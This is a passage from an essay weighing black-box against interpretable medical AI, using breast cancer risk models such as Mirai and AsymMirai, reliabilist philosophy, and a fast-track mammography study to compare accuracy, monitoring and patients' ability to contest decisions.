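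Some of the gap could come from shortcuts. In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut mammograms from 47,174 patients in New York into small patches, grouped the patches by the features Mirai's front end gave them, and looked for groups associated with higher risk. Some showed dense tissue or specks of calcium. Others showed mostly skin markers or the metal clips that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy. A clip may predict cancer because it reflects the patient's medical history, and it could do so at almost any hospital. A doctor who already knew about the biopsy would then count it twice.

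This study is weaker evidence about the gap than it first appears. Jia and colleagues fitted their own simple model to the front end's features, so they showed that Mirai could use the clips, but not that its final score depends on them. AsymMirai uses the same front end, and a clip in one breast makes the two breasts differ, so AsymMirai may rely on clips too. Erasing the clips from the images and rerunning both models would test this directly.

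It may still be possible to build a better simple model. AsymMirai gives one score for all five years, while Mirai gives a separate score for each. AsymMirai also compares the two breasts without aligning them first, and it uses a front end designed for Mirai. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) replaced that front end with one trained on 821,326 mammograms and their radiology reports. On patients from Boston University, AsymMirai's AUC rose by roughly 26% to 36%. The team also trained the new version on local patients and taught it to imitate Mirai's scores, so the new front end may not explain all of this large improvement. A version that kept a transformer still did better.

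So at least part of the original gap seems to have come from how Rudin's group built AsymMirai, and nobody has yet separated the causes of the rest. At Emory, the five-year gap almost disappeared in women under 50 (0.65 against 0.66) but widened to 0.07 in women aged 50 to 70. This age difference fits more than one explanation, since older women have had more time to develop calcifications and to have biopsies.

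### The argument from reliability

Rudin's proposed rule applies only when a readable model performs equally well, so it would not forbid Mirai. If a gap in accuracy remains and is real, somebody has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the opacity.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often accepts this kind of trade-off. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled explanation of how it works. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London as saying that medical knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, and that patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing. He adds that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

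Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, imagined a cancer patient choosing between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate, and asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Most people would probably say no, but the example assumes that everyone knows the cure rates and that they apply to this patient. It also leaves out a third option, an interpretable AI surgeon with a cure rate of 88% or 90%, which Rudin would want people to look for.

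Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a philosophical basis, *computational reliabilism*, which adapts an older theory of knowledge that says a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because he counted. He is justified even if he can't explain arithmetic, because counting small numbers usually works. That paper applied the idea to computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extended it to machine learning.

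The theory asks for more than a good test score. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists three kinds of evidence that Durán accepts for reliability:

- the technical quality of the algorithm's design, implementation and maintenance;
- its fit with established science, including the judgement of experts;
- the processes by which different communities come to accept it.

*From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, says that an algorithm can make occasional errors and still justify belief if it is reliable overall.

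### Past performance

One objection is that researchers measure reliability under past conditions. Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.77 in Sweden, 0.71 at Emory and 0.64 in the small Cedars-Sinai sample, so a hospital can't rely on a single figure. A new scanner or a different group of patients might change the AUC again.

A reliabilist can answer that this is a reason to keep testing, and that readable models also fail when conditions change. Doctors similarly keep watching for side effects after a drug goes on sale. This is a fair reply, but regulators usually require randomised trials before they approve a drug, whereas the evidence for most of the models in this dispute comes from old records. The argument therefore supports a black box that has been through a good trial much more strongly than one with only a high AUC.

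Monitoring also depends on access to the results. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* compares Mirai with three other algorithms on different makes of machine in the British screening programme. It reports each algorithm under an alias because of agreements with the companies. A hospital can learn from the study that the make of machine affects performance, but not which algorithm to trust on its own machines.

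### Catching mistakes

Another objection is that people are less likely to catch a black box's mistakes. Donnelly and colleagues show three women whom AsymMirai wrongly rated as moderate or high risk. In each case, the red box and the picture revealed a likely cause of the error, such as an implant missing from one view. Mirai also gave two of the women high scores, but a radiologist using it would have seen only the number.

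But Mirai correctly rated the third woman as low risk. Defenders of black boxes can argue that avoiding a mistake is better than making one that is easy to explain. They can also cite the experiment in which people who saw explanations still gave defective dog-breed classifiers a neutral rating.

Readability had another benefit at Emory. When AsymMirai's box fell in nearly the same place at successive screenings, its predictions were much more accurate, with a three-year AUC of 0.92. This result came from only 183 women, and the researchers chose the cut-off for how close the boxes had to be after looking at the data, so it needs another test. If the result holds up, doctors would have a way to tell when to trust the model. The researchers also checked whether steady scores over time could show when to trust Mirai, but did not find them to be a reliable sign.

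The hypothetical intensive-care models described earlier can show what the disagreement turns on. The black box caught 85% of imminent cardiac arrests and the readable model 75%. Suppose that at some hospitals, a change in the data cuts the black box's rate to 55% without anyone noticing, while staff with the readable model spot the problem and keep its rate at 75%. If p is the share of hospitals where this happens, the two models do equally well overall when

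85 − 30p = 75,

which gives p = 1/3. Below that, the black box catches more cases despite its hidden failures. Rudin's side would expect p to be high and the original gap of 10 points to be rare. Reliabilists would expect monitoring to keep p low. Both are factual claims, and the answer will vary from one use to another.

### Explaining and contesting a decision

Some objections apply even to a black box that never gets worse. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, argues that having good reason to believe a result (epistemic justification) is different from having good reason to act on it (normative justification). A doctor may have excellent reason to believe that a patient is at high risk and still owe her an explanation before recommending surgery.

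*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* warns that black boxes could bring back paternalistic medicine, in which patients do as they are told. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that good care includes being able to explain a diagnosis or treatment, so a doctor who follows a black box without understanding its reasons gives worse care even when the advice is right.

The best answer to this is that a doctor can explain a good deal without knowing how the model works. She can tell a patient how often women with the patient's score develop cancer, what an extra scan would involve, and what might happen without one. The patient can then decide for herself, as she could with a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma consider whether reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust, so the two sides may be closer than they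 seem.

That answer works less well outside medicine. A defendant, for example, can't refuse a sentence the way a patient can refuse a treatment. To contest a score like the one that led to Glenn Rodriguez being denied parole, a defendant needs to know which facts went into it and how much each one counted. Knowing that the model is right 90% of the time would not help him show that it was wrong about him. A small gain in accuracy is therefore a weak reason for courts to accept an opaque model, and the readable models described earlier suggest there may be no gain at all.

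### Three ways to use a black box

A hospital with a good black box can let it guide decisions directly, use it to discover a pattern and then rely on a readable model of that pattern, or use it only to choose whom to test further. The table compares these policies for breast cancer and sudden cardiac death, using the ECG team's figures from the review stage.

| Policy | Breast cancer | Sudden cardiac death |
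|---|---|---|
| Use the black box directly | Five-year AUC of 0.71 at Emory | One-year AUC of 0.84 |
| Discover a pattern and use a readable model | AUC of 0.66, if AsymMirai counts as readable | AUC of 0.58 from the slurring alone |
| Choose whom to test further | A biopsy can confirm a cancer that is already there | An ultrasound misses many people at risk |

Using the black box directly keeps all of its accuracy, along with the problems just described. This is easiest to defend when the black box is much more accurate than an interpretable model, a trial has shown a benefit, and a wrong decision can be reversed.

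Replacing the black box with a readable model is attractive when people can name most of what the black box found. For breast cancer, the replacement loses between a quarter and a half of the above-chance AUC at five years in the two larger studies. For the ECG, it would lose about three quarters, since it would keep only (0.58 − 0.5)/(0.84 − 0.5), or 24%. A hospital that insisted on the readable model would therefore give up most of the network's ability to find people at risk. The discovery could still be useful, because it gives heart researchers something to study.

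Obermeyer suggests the third policy for his own network. He told Scientific American that "you don't have to believe the AI at all", because doctors can use it to decide who should have more tests. Rudin accepts black boxes when a person can check the output, so she might agree. Mathematical proofs are an easy case, because a proof checker can verify them without anyone understanding the model that found them.

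*Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this policy with Mirai at a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. On certain days, women with scores in about the top tenth could have a radiologist read their mammogram immediately and, if necessary, have further imaging the same day. Women with high scores who came on other days received ordinary care.

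Six of the 100 women who took up the offer had cancer, compared with two of the 858 women screened on the same days whose scores were not high. Among women diagnosed with cancer after screening, the average wait from mammogram to biopsy was 9.5 days in the fast group and 73.8 days for those with high scores on other days. Fast-tracking did not make other patients wait longer. Across the whole study, Mirai flagged 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found. The other eight women were still diagnosed because their mammograms were read in the usual way.

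The study shows that the policy can save time, but it was too small to show whether the policy saves lives. It also suggests that doctors may not ignore the score as completely as Obermeyer's remark implies. Radiologists called back 31% of the women in the fast group for more imaging, compared with 21.5% of the high-scoring women on other days. Chung and colleagues think that knowing about the high score may have been one reason. If a hospital paid for the extra tests by cutting back on everyone else's, women would lose tests because of a low score that they could not easily contest.

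The policy also needs a second test that can catch the black box's mistakes. A biopsy does this well for a cancer that exists now, but it can't check a prediction about one that may develop in four years. The problem is worse for the ECG network. Obermeyer proposes following up its predictions with traditional risk markers, which would help people who have never had the ultrasound. But the network is most useful for finding people whom the ultrasound misses, so a doctor who checked its predictions with the ultrasound would wrongly reassure many of the people it had correctly flagged.
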